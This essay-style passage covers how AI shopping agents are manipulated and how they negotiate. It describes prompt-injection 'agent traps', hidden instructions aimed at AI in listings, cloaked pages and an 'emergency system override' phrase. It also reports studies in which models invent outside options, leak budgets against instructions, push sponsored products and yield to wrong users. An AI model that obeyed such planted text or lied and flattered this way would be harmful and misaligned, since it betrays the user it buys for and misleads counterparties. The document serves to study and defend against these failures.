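A dishonest seller with his own website can control much more than the product description. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a paper on making agents more reliable, describes several kinds of deceptive page to test them on. A page may have misleading colours or labels that make an agent press the wrong button. It may show a forged price or policy, or include a control that looks routine but does something harmful, such as a "submit" button that starts a download. The laptop buyer's agent might press a "continue" button that also adds a $90 protection plan. The agent's best defence is to compare the final order with the user's request before paying.

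Legal scholars also use the word *sludge* for deliberately making an action harder than necessary, such as by requiring twelve steps on a refund form. An agent may cope with sludge better than a person because it doesn't lose free time to the extra steps.

Franklin and colleagues put such tactics into a wider classification of what they call agent traps, based on the part of the agent's work that each one attacks:

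- *Content injection* targets what the agent perceives, for example with instructions that people can't see.
- *Semantic manipulation* targets its reasoning, for example with slanted wording.
- *Cognitive state* traps target memory and the sources from which the agent retrieves information.
- *Behavioural control* traps try to make it take a particular action, such as revealing private data.
- *Systemic* traps target groups of agents, for example by creating many fake identities to sway a collective decision.
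- *Human-in-the-loop* traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising it.

Several of the listed tactics involve no false statement about a product and no obvious instruction. A filter for commands alone would miss slanted wording, and a check limited to the listing would miss a false recommendation planted elsewhere. In the laptop case, a dealer might post invented praise on a discussion site months before any agent searches for "reliable used laptops" and finds what looks like an independent opinion.

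Sellers have more reason to plant recommendations if agents tend to agree with one another. In 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked current models to recommend products in 161 categories, and in 28 of them every model preferred the same product. If those preferences depend on the same few web pages, a seller who influenced those pages could reach the users of many agents. The survey did not find that anyone had done this, and the models may agree in some categories because one product is best.

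The models also had preferences that didn't come from outside sellers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each tended to recommend their own company's coding tool. A related problem arises when the business behind a shopping agent earns money from certain sales. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on flight bookings in which the user's interests conflicted with the platform's. Fifteen chose a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The ACES study had a seemingly opposite result, but its label only identified an advertiser, whereas the platform in the flight study had an interest in the sale. An agent that resists sellers well may still need protection from its operator's incentives.

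It is unclear how often real sellers use these tactics. Franklin wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. A proof of concept shows that an attack can work, but not that many shops have tried it. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others.

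### Will stronger models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that stronger models resist crude manipulation better. In the simulated restaurants, most of the stronger models resisted fake awards that fooled the small ones. Newer models in the ACES study also followed simple shopping instructions almost perfectly and made fewer mistakes when one product was plainly better than the rest. If this continues, writing "emergency system override" in a listing will soon stop working.

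The other biases have been more persistent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both resisted most of the deceptive descriptions but still favoured the first offer. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of data didn't help much either, which suggests that the bias doesn't come from how models see a page.

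A later poster on the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports the same general pattern with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Sponsored labels reduce sales, platform promotion increases them, and rewritten descriptions can increase a product's share of sales. Developers have since replaced these models too, so the effect sizes may have changed again.

The sellers in both studies were also much less persistent than real ones would be. In ACES, each seller had one attempt at a better description. Suppose each new attempt independently had a 25% chance of a large gain, roughly the share of product and model combinations that showed one. A seller who tried five descriptions would then have a 76% chance of finding at least one that worked. The attempts would not be independent, since some products may be hard to promote to any model, but a seller can find an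 agent's weakness without understanding it, by measuring his results and trying again.

Sellers may also be able to hide manipulation from users. Franklin and colleagues describe websites that detect a visiting agent and show it a different page from the one people see. A user who checked the page would find nothing wrong. Requiring agents to identify themselves might help honest shops serve them, but it would also make this trick easier.

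Competition limits what sellers can gain. Their shares of sales always add up to 100%, so if all laptop sellers rewrite their descriptions, most of the advantages should cancel out. Developers can also run tests like ACES before each release and train away the worst biases. It seems most likely that blatant tricks will stop working while sellers keep finding small advantages, especially just after a model upgrade. Better models will help, but a spending limit, a waiting period and a table of facts should remain useful because they don't depend on the model detecting the trick.

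### What to infer about a seller caught manipulating

Suppose the agent discovers that a laptop's listing contains hidden text addressed to AI systems. The text is direct evidence only about how the seller markets the laptop. It is also evidence that the laptop is bad if sellers of bad laptops hide such text more often than sellers of good ones.

In this example, half of all laptops are good, and 20% of people selling good ones and 40% of people selling bad ones include hidden text in their listings. Finding hidden text then lowers the chance that a laptop is good from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. If both groups are equally likely to include it, the chance stays at 50%. This could happen if all sellers use the same listing software and it adds the text automatically.

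Sellers of bad products may not manipulate more than sellers of good ones. A man selling one faulty laptop has a strong motive to manipulate buyers, because nobody will buy it on its merits. But a dealer with good laptops may also badly want to be noticed, since satisfied customers come back. Franklin and colleagues mention researchers who hide instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers, as a kind of "self-defence" against automated review, and some of those papers may well be good.

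The inference also weakens as a trick becomes common. If 80% of sellers with good laptops and 90% of sellers with bad ones used concealed text, finding it would lower the chance that a laptop is good only from 50% to 47%. An agent that rejected every such listing would have few laptops left to choose from.

#### The seller's other claims

Manipulation is stronger evidence about the seller's benevolence weight, λ, and therefore about how much to believe what else he has written. In the earlier example, a paid reviewer was equally likely to have λ = 0.9 or λ = 0.1, and his "buy it" raised the agent's belief that the laptop was good from 50% to 64%. If the agent catches him manipulating, and selfish reviewers manipulate four times as often as benevolent ones, the chance that he is benevolent falls from 50% to 20%. His recommendation then raises the agent's belief to only 56%.

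The agent's belief that the laptop is good falls in this calculation only because the agent has lost part of its reason for holding it. If manipulation is also twice as common among people promoting bad laptops, the belief falls further, to about 39%. An agent should keep these two steps separate, because an independent inspection can replace the seller's word about the laptop, but his honesty still matters for anything he has yet to do, such as packing the laptop properly or honouring a warranty.

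#### What the trick was meant to hide

Some tricks reveal more about the product than others. If the seller has edited a battery report to show 90%, the agent can be fairly sure that the real figure is lower, since a seller with a genuine 90% report would have no reason to forge one. Invented customer numbers are much weaker evidence about the battery, and a false rumour about rival shops is almost no evidence at all. The agent should therefore lower its estimate most for whatever the seller falsified.

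The agent also has to consider who was responsible. A seller normally controls his own description, but anyone may be able to write a review. If agents rejected every product with fake praise, a seller could damage an honest rival by buying him fifty suspicious five-star reviews. The agent can safely ignore the fake reviews and blame the seller only if there is better evidence, such as odd phrases from the reviews that also appear in his own messages.

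How the agent should act depends on the alternatives. If twenty similar laptops are on sale at about $500, even a small loss of confidence in the seller is reason enough to buy another one. If this is the only model that runs the user's software, the agent might still buy it after an independent inspection and pay through escrow. In either case, it should tell the user that the seller hid instructions to AI systems in his listing, because the user would probably want to know that before buying.

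## Inferring a counterparty's aims in negotiation and procurement

A laptop seller who describes the battery honestly will still usually hide the lowest price he would accept. The buyer's agent similarly keeps the most the user would pay secret, because the seller could charge more if he knew it. Each side must work out the other's limit from offers, remarks and timing, while revealing as little as possible about its own.

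### The range of possible prices

A *reservation price* is the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. It depends on the party's *outside option*, the best thing they can do if this deal fails. Suppose a local shop would pay the seller $430 for the laptop, and the agent has found an equally good one elsewhere for $530. The seller should refuse anything below $430, and the agent should refuse to pay more than $530, even though the user has allowed it to spend $550, because it could buy the other laptop for less. The spending limit would become the agent's reservation price only if the alternatives cost more than $550.

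The prices from $430 to $530 are the *zone of possible agreement*. Any price between those limits leaves both sides better off than their outside options, but the seller wants a higher price and the user a lower one. At $480, each side gains $50, while at $520 the seller gains $90 and the user $10. If the shop had offered the seller $540, no price would suit both sides, and the agent should buy the other laptop instead of continuing to bargain.

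The agent has to infer more than the seller's limit. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI negotiators, also gives each simulated counterparty a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). An agent can easily confuse these with the limit. A gruff seller may be willing to take $430, while a friendly one may have a better offer and no reason to go below $520.

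### A rival offer of $520

Suppose the agent offers $480 through the marketplace's checkout, and the seller replies that another buyer has offered $520. If this is true, $480 probably won't be enough, but if he is bluffing, he may still accept it. He can make the claim whether or not it is true, but it is still evidence of a rival buyer if sellers who have one are more likely to make it.

Say the agent thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of such a rival. A seller with a rival would mention it 90% of the time, and a seller without one would invent it 40% of the time. The chance that the rival exists is then

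(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 = 49%

The chance that a claimed rival exists depends heavily on how common bluffing is. If only 10% of sellers without a rival would invent one, the chance would be 79%. If 90% would, it would stay at 30%, because sellers with and without a rival would be equally likely to mention one. Under the original assumptions, there is only a 7% chance that a seller who never mentions a rival has one.

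The agent still has to decide whether to beat the $520. Suppose an offer of $525 would certainly succeed, and a seller without a rival would accept $480. Paying $525 saves the user $5 compared with the $530 laptop. Holding at $480 saves $50 if the seller is bluffing and nothing if he isn't, or about $25 on average. The agent should therefore hold unless it is more than 90% sure that the rival exists.

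The answer changes if the user has no good alternative. If this laptop is worth $700 to the user and no other will do, paying $525 gains $175 for certain, while holding at $480 gains $112 on average. The agent's belief about the rival is the same as before, but the user would lose much more by missing out on the laptop.

The agent can also test the seller's claim by declining to match the $520 offer and leaving its own $480 offer open until the next evening. A seller who really has a $520 offer will probably take it. Suppose 20% of sellers with another buyer would come back to the agent, and 80% of those without one. If this seller comes back, the chance that he had another buyer falls from 49% to 19%. Coming back wouldn't prove that he lied, since the other buyer may have changed their mind.

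### What concessions, delays and questions reveal

A seller's price cuts often shrink as he approaches his limit. Zhang and colleagues built their simulated sellers on this pattern. Apart from some random variation, each new price follows the rule

next price = last price − fraction × (last price − limit)

Suppose the laptop's seller asks for $500, then $480, then $468. The second cut is 60% of the first. If the pattern continues, the remaining cuts will add up to $18, so his limit is about $450.

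Real sellers are less regular. They like round numbers, and a seller who knows about the pattern can shrink his cuts early to seem close to his limit. A large cut may mean that the seller is far from his limit or just in a hurry. The listing's earlier cuts, from $620 to $560 and then to $500, were equal, so they gave no sign of where he would stop. The agent should treat $450 as one estimate to compare with others, such as what local shops pay for the same model.

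Delay can reveal how much a party needs the deal. In standard bargaining models, the side that loses less by waiting gets more of the gain. A seller who usually answers within an hour but takes two days to answer an offer of $480 may be waiting for a better offer, or he may be away. Delay is weaker evidence if a program is writing for him. Liang and Xu (2026) point out in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that a round of messages between AI agents takes seconds, while how much delay hurts the people they represent depends on things like approval procedures.

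Questions show what the other side doesn't know and might act on. If the user is buying a laptop, "Could you collect it tonight?" suggests that the seller is in a hurry. "What's your budget?" suggests that he may set the price by what the user can afford instead of what the laptop is worth.

The agent's own messages reveal just as much. If it asks whether the laptop will arrive by Friday, the seller learns that the user has a deadline. Replying "that's within budget" to a price of $500 tells the seller that he could have asked for more. The agent's offers can also reveal the user's limit. If it offers $430, $490 and then $520, its increase has halved from $60 to $30, and a seller who expects it to keep halving can work out that the agent will stop at $550.

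### Buyers with more to spend

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers negotiate with AI sellers. They collected 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and sampled 50 for the negotiations. Nine models each played both roles. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

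The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. On a $500 laptop, those differences would be $13 and about $75. A user who pays for a better shopping agent may therefore gain less than expected, although these models are now old and GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator of the nine.

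Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. The budget limit itself probably explains part of this gap, because a buyer that can spend only the wholesale cost cannot accept a small discount without going over budget.

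Some buyers paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked early on about the buyer's budget. The buyers had been told not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did anyway. The sellers then based their offers on that figure, and the buyers accepted without objecting.

A developer can reduce both problems by withholding the $550 limit from the bargaining model, which then can't reveal it. The model could instead work from a target based on the prices of similar laptops, such as $480, while the payment software enforces the limit. The model may then turn down a price the user would have accepted, so it should be able to ask the user before it walks away. The payment check is still necessary because some models ignore their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did so in about 12% of cases.

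This experiment measured prices, not what the buyers believed about the sellers. A buyer that got a poor discount might have misjudged the wholesale cost, or it might have guessed it correctly but stopped bargaining too soon.

### Knowing the other side's position and using it

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people negotiating over the same house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each playing both sides, typically settled at the seller's limit of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. When selling, three of the models often revealed their limits early, against instructions.

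The researchers then varied how good each side's outside option was and how much time pressure it faced. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but when GPT-4.1-nano had details of the house, its median price was $235,000 regardless of whether the seller or the buyer was strong or weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored the balance of power, but the study recorded offers rather than beliefs, so a strong buyer that paid the maximum may have judged the seller correctly and failed to use its own advantage.

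Zhang and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They had 13 models negotiate a price with a simulated counterparty and state their beliefs about its limit, urgency and stance, all of which the researchers knew. Each model played 1,800 negotiations against the same counterparty program, so differences in the results came from the models. The table shows five of the 13 models. A belief error of zero would mean a model had judged all three traits perfectly.

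| Model | Share of the possible gain | Belief error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 0.251 |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least accurate, yet Gemini got slightly better prices. No leading model's beliefs were more accurate after ten rounds of conversation than at the start, and some became less accurate, mainly because the models misjudged the counterparty's stance.

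In another version, the researchers gave the models the correct probabilities for the counterparty's hidden traits, calculated from everything that had happened so far. This closed 1% of the gap to an ideal negotiator for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models the true traits helped both much more. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since certain knowledge is more useful than probabilities. But the result suggests that an agent may gain more from one checkable fact, such as the local shop's buying price, than from a careful estimate of the seller's limit.

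All 13 models also got a smaller share of the gain, by about one to six percentage points, when the counterparty's messages gave real clues to its stance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The effect shrank when the models bargained over real Amazon products with a known reference price. A seller may therefore gain by using a friendly agent, especially for goods whose value is hard to look up. Shah and colleagues cite *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports that agents that seemed warm reached agreement more often in a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents.

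#### More information, worse results

When a negotiation covers several terms, an agent can also use what it knows about the other side to propose trades. If the laptop's seller cares most about being paid quickly and the user cares most about price, the agent can offer to pay today in return for a discount. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether models make such trades. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other side wanted.

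Sellers did worse when only they had the list. Their average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal, while the buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood what the other side wanted, but sellers tended to offer those things without asking for enough in return.

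Requiring each side to name a concession and what it wanted in return did not solve the problem. When both sides had the list, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. For sedans, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price. An agent buying a laptop should therefore be wary of bargaining from the seller's $500, and could open with an offer based on recent sales.

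These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that knowledge of the other side often fails to improve a model's bargaining. They also fit the earlier experiments in which models predicted an opponent's moves but didn't respond well to them. Cosentino and colleagues tested how well models use information more than how well they infer it, since they supplied the information. But models without the list still identified the other side's priorities more often than chance, so they inferred something from the conversation alone.

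One possible remedy is to have ordinary software track the probabilities. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines a language model's reading of what the parties say with Bayesian calculations based on their offers. Negotiators using this method reached full agreement more consistently than those relying on offers alone or on a language model's direct guesses. The method estimates the parties' preferences but not yet their reservation prices, which matter most when price is the only issue, as in buying a laptop.

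### Private costs and private demand

Companies face the same problem in procurement, when they buy from suppliers. A supplier usually knows its own costs better than the buyer does, and the buyer knows how much it needs. The supplier may overstate its costs to justify a higher price, and the buyer may act as if it needs less than it does so that the supplier won't ask for a larger share of the profit.

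A company can sometimes learn a supplier's costs by offering a choice of contracts, which economists call *screening*. Suppose a refurbisher's cost is either $300 or $400 per laptop, and a company offers to buy 20 laptops at $420 each or 50 at $370. If his cost is $400, he would earn a $400 profit on the smaller order but lose $1,500 on the larger one. If his cost is $300, he would earn $2,400 on the smaller order and $3,500 on the larger. The company can therefore infer his cost from the order he chooses, even if it can't rely on anything he says about it.

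Liang and Xu tested whether language models bargain in this way. Their buyer resold goods for $60 each and expected to sell either about 80 or about 40. The seller, whose cost was $30 each, knew only that the two amounts were equally likely. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

The sellers made little attempt to screen buyers. When they went first, they proposed an average of 60.5 units, close to the average of 80 and 40 but suited to neither type of buyer. Buyers who went first mostly proposed quantities close to their real needs. According to an analysis of their reasoning, buyers with high demand sometimes imitated low-demand buyers, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when theory predicts the most imitation. This is indirect evidence about inference, since the researchers studied offers and written reasoning and did not ask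 the sellers how likely they thought high demand was.

#### Which model sells, and how patient it is

The split of the profit depended on which company's model was buying and which was selling. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the buyer got 79% of the profit. When they swapped roles, the buyer got 61%, 18 percentage points less. For the other pairs of leading models, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 and 11 points. A model's general ability was a poor guide to the split, because Qwen3-Max was one of the strongest models in the study but the weakest seller against other companies' models.

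Patience explained more of how the profit was split than anything else the researchers varied. They told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round. A patient agent lost 10% per round and the least patient lost 60%. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got 71% of the profit on average if they were patient and the seller was very impatient, but only 40% if the reverse was true. Theory predicts 91% and 13%.

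Liang and Xu report that the factors they studied explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and that patience accounted for 90% of that explained share. Most of the differences between individual deals therefore had other causes. The experiment also doesn't show whether models can infer patience, because both sides already knew it. The agent buying the laptop would have to guess the seller's patience from remarks like "if you pay today".

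*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models over a simulated year of buying from suppliers. On its measure of negotiation, the models scored only 0.10 to 0.31 above the 0.50 they would have gotten by accepting every supplier's first price. None bargained down to the lowest price a supplier could accept. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the model rejected the offer. The suppliers almost never walked away, which suggests that the models could have pushed harder. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat purchases from the same honest supplier also cost more than they would have if the prices had come in random order, so there is no sign that the models learned how low a supplier would go. But the benchmark's score is based on prices, so it does not show what the models believed.

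#### Automated negotiation with real suppliers

Large companies already use software to negotiate with suppliers. Walmart tested Pactum's chatbot on contracts for goods and services such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to a *Harvard Business Review* account quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, compared with a target of 20%. Negotiations took an average of 11 days, saved Walmart 1.5% and gave it another 35 days to pay. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, and that savings averaged 3% when it negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once.

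These savings could come from good estimates of what each supplier would accept, or from asking for better terms on small contracts that nobody previously had time to negotiate. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that the shipping company Maersk got better prices as its system completed more rounds with a particular supplier. This is the best hint of a system learning about a counterparty, but the supplier may also have become more willing to make concessions as the relationship developed.

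Pactum says on its website that it has carried out more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations for Honeywell and improved the company's payment terms by 10%. Thunderbird School of Global Management's case study of the Walmart and Maersk pilots, *Pactum’s AI Contract Negotiations*, also found efficiency gains and savings but describes difficulties in maintaining relationships with suppliers. A supplier who feels squeezed may give the next buyer better service, and a saving of 1.5% doesn't account for that. Companies also differ in how much they let the software decide. At Maersk a person approves the final agreement, while Walmart lets its system settle some replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without approval. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), companies are still working out how much authority to give such software.

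### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and bargained on Slack without consulting the employees. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

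Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In the run that counted and one other, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were fairly large, since the average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

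In Project Deal, the advantage was about the same for buyers and sellers, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered much more. This may be because only the sellers in their study knew the wholesale cost, while both sides in Project Deal had private limits. Anthropic compared only two models. Its agents could also choose which deals to pursue, so part of the advantage may come from finding better deals.

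The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, but each run gave them different items, which would have made a difference of a few dollars hard to spot. A user with a single laptop and no second run for comparison would be even less likely to notice.

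Project Deal measured prices and satisfaction, so it can't show whether Opus was better at judging what the other side would accept. In one conversation, an agent looking for a bicycle revealed a limit when it said, in the cowboy style its owner had requested, that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket". The seller asked for $75 and they agreed on $65. The remark may have cost the buyer nothing, but a seller trying to get the highest price could have started closer to $100.

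Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, once it adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen. Users may therefore gain more from learning more about what a laptop is worth than from telling their agent to be tough.

### Honesty toward the seller

The agent works for the user, but it still has some duties toward the seller. Claude's constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. The constitution also asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and allows it to be suspicious of those that act with ill intent. Three cases show how much these duties leave undecided.

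#### Inventing another laptop

Suppose the agent writes, "I've found the same model for $450," when the cheapest one it has found costs $530. This is a lie, and an honest agent can't send it, even to save the user $30. Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini invented outside options in 7% of its negotiations over the house, compared with 3% for people.

One argument for allowing such bluffs is that both sides expect them, and a user whose agent can't invent another laptop is at a disadvantage against a seller who can invent a rival buyer. But the agent can discount the seller's bluffs, as in the $520 example, so the user loses only what the agent's own bluffs would have gained, and that gain is limited if sellers expect bluffs. The agent can also look for a laptop that really does cost $450 and send the seller a link, which is more convincing than an unsupported claim, true or false.

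"I won't pay more than $480" is harder to judge than a claim about an invented laptop, because it describes what the agent intends to do. It is honest if the agent will walk away at $481, and dishonest if it plans to pay $500 when the seller refuses. "My offer is $480" is safer, since it is true either way.

Small made-up details can cross the same line. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with someone's dog claimed to have been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. That claim did little harm, but an agent buying a laptop could win a discount from a sympathetic seller by saying "my daughter needs it for school on Monday", which would be a lie if the user had no daughter.

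#### Keeping the limit private

The agent can be honest without telling the seller about the $550. The figure is about the user's finances, and revealing it would help the seller at the user's expense. If he asks, the agent can say it doesn't discuss budgets, then make an offer.

The agent should give this answer whatever the limit is. If it disclosed low limits and withheld only high ones, sellers would learn that a refusal meant the user had more to spend. The agent should also avoid statements that are true but misleading. Suppose the user first said, "Ideally under $480," and later raised the limit to $550. Telling the seller, "My user asked for something under $480," would be accurate, but the agent would be saying it to make him believe something false.

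Facts that affect the seller's safety are different. If the agent learns that the manufacturer has recalled the battery as a fire risk, it should tell the seller even if the user no longer wants the laptop. Telling him does the user almost no harm, and keeping quiet would be inconsiderate.

The seller may also have an AI agent that reveals his limit by mistake. If it writes, "He'd take $430," the buyer's agent can reasonably use that information, just as a person would if the seller had said it himself. Tricking the seller's agent into revealing the figure, for example by pretending to be the seller, would be dishonest. The ratings in Project Deal suggest that the seller might never find out, but that wouldn't make the deception more acceptable.

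#### A seller who needs the money tonight

Suppose the seller writes, "I need $400 for rent by tonight." This invites low offers, so a seller who wanted a high price would have little reason to invent it. But a thief might, because it explains why he wants a quick bank transfer. So the agent should keep insisting on the marketplace's checkout, even if that means the seller can't have the money tonight.

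If the seller is telling the truth, his outside option has probably become worse. A pawnshop that is still open might give him $300, so he might accept $310. The agent doesn't represent his interests, and he would be $10 better off than at the pawnshop. An agent that ignored everything it learned about a seller's urgency would also make the user pay more than necessary in many ordinary sales, such as when someone is clearing out a flat before moving.

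But consideration has to rule out something that honesty allows. It should at least rule out making his situation worse to get a better price, for example by agreeing to $400 in the afternoon and demanding $310 in the evening, when he has no time to find another buyer. It probably also rules out exploiting his fear of losing his home. Reasonable people would disagree about whether it rules out a plain offer of $310.

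The agent often doesn't have to decide this alone. At $430, the user would still save $100 compared with the other laptop, and the seller would get enough for his rent. The agent can tell the user what the seller wrote and ask whether to offer $430 or a lower price. Some users would want the lowest possible price, but others would be unhappy to learn afterwards that their agent had used a stranger's need for rent money to save them another $120.

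## How much to trust, and when to check

If a test of laptop-buying agents counted only successful lies, an agent that disbelieved every seller would get a perfect score, even though it would turn down a lot of good laptops. That agent would be no better at telling honest sellers from dishonest ones than an agent that believed every seller and bought good and bad laptops alike.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the two things separately. *Discrimination* (d′) is how much more readily an agent accepts good advice than bad. *Bias* (c) is how reluctant it is to accept advice of any kind, so a credulous agent has a negative c. Both depend on the share of good advice the agent accepts, H, and the share of bad advice it accepts, F:

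d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%, and about -1 for 16% and about -2 for 2%.

Suppose one agent accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, which gives it a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second agent accepts 50% of true claims and 2% of false ones. Its d′ is also about 2, but its c is about 1. The second agent accepts far fewer false claims only because it is harder to convince.

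### Users who push back

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both quantities in seven models. They picked questions that a model answered consistently, some rightly and some wrongly. A simulated user then pressed the model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or from a wrong answer to the right one. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand, but never gave a reason that the model could check.

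GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling right users from wrong ones, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9 and gave in readily whether or not the user was right. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly everyone. When users cited a textbook instead of simply disagreeing, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but the two GPT-6 models gave in to it less often.

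The researchers also told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when re-examined. The table shows the results when the user claimed expertise.

| Model | Instruction | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Evidence only | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | unreliable | unreliable |
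| Llama 3.3 70B | Evidence only | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Evidence only | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna almost stopped giving in to users who were wrong, but it also rejected about half of the corrections it had previously accepted. Its ability to tell right users from wrong ones barely changed, so testing it only on wrong users would make the instruction look much more effective than it was. Across all the kinds of pressure, the instruction reliably improved this ability only for Llama, partly because Llama had initially agreed with almost everybody.

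All this pressure came from users, so applying the results to sellers is an inference. Models have good reason to defer to a user, who is their principal and often knows things they don't, and they may be warier of a stranger's listing. But pressure from other AI systems seems to cause similar trouble. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers that all gave a wrong answer led models into errors much more strongly than peers that all gave the right answer corrected them. Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help.

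A second experiment by Basta and colleagues is more encouraging. The models worked in customer support and were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule under pressure, including Llama, which had easily given up its correct answers. Llama only had to check whether the confirmation had arrived, not judge whether the customer was honest. A shopping agent could follow a similar rule, such as paying only when the marketplace's own page shows that escrow is active. But the experiment used only one type of request, and few of a buyer's decisions come with such a clear signal.

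### Helpful and malicious advisers

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson and colleagues directly tested advice from a third party on six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models did three kinds of task. In four web-navigation tasks, the agent had to find a safe game download among real sites, some of which carried viruses. In ten shopping tasks, it had to choose the best of four listings for the same kind of item, one of which was a real scam from Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji. In ten programming tasks, it had to pick the only one of four code changes that safely fixed a security flaw.

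GPT-5 played an adviser who knew the right answer and sent a short message before each decision. The helpful adviser recommended the right choice, and the malicious adviser argued against that choice or for a bad one. For example, when the agent was choosing a classic Camaro, the malicious adviser praised a convertible for costing half as much as the alternatives, while the helpful adviser treated the low price as a reason for caution.

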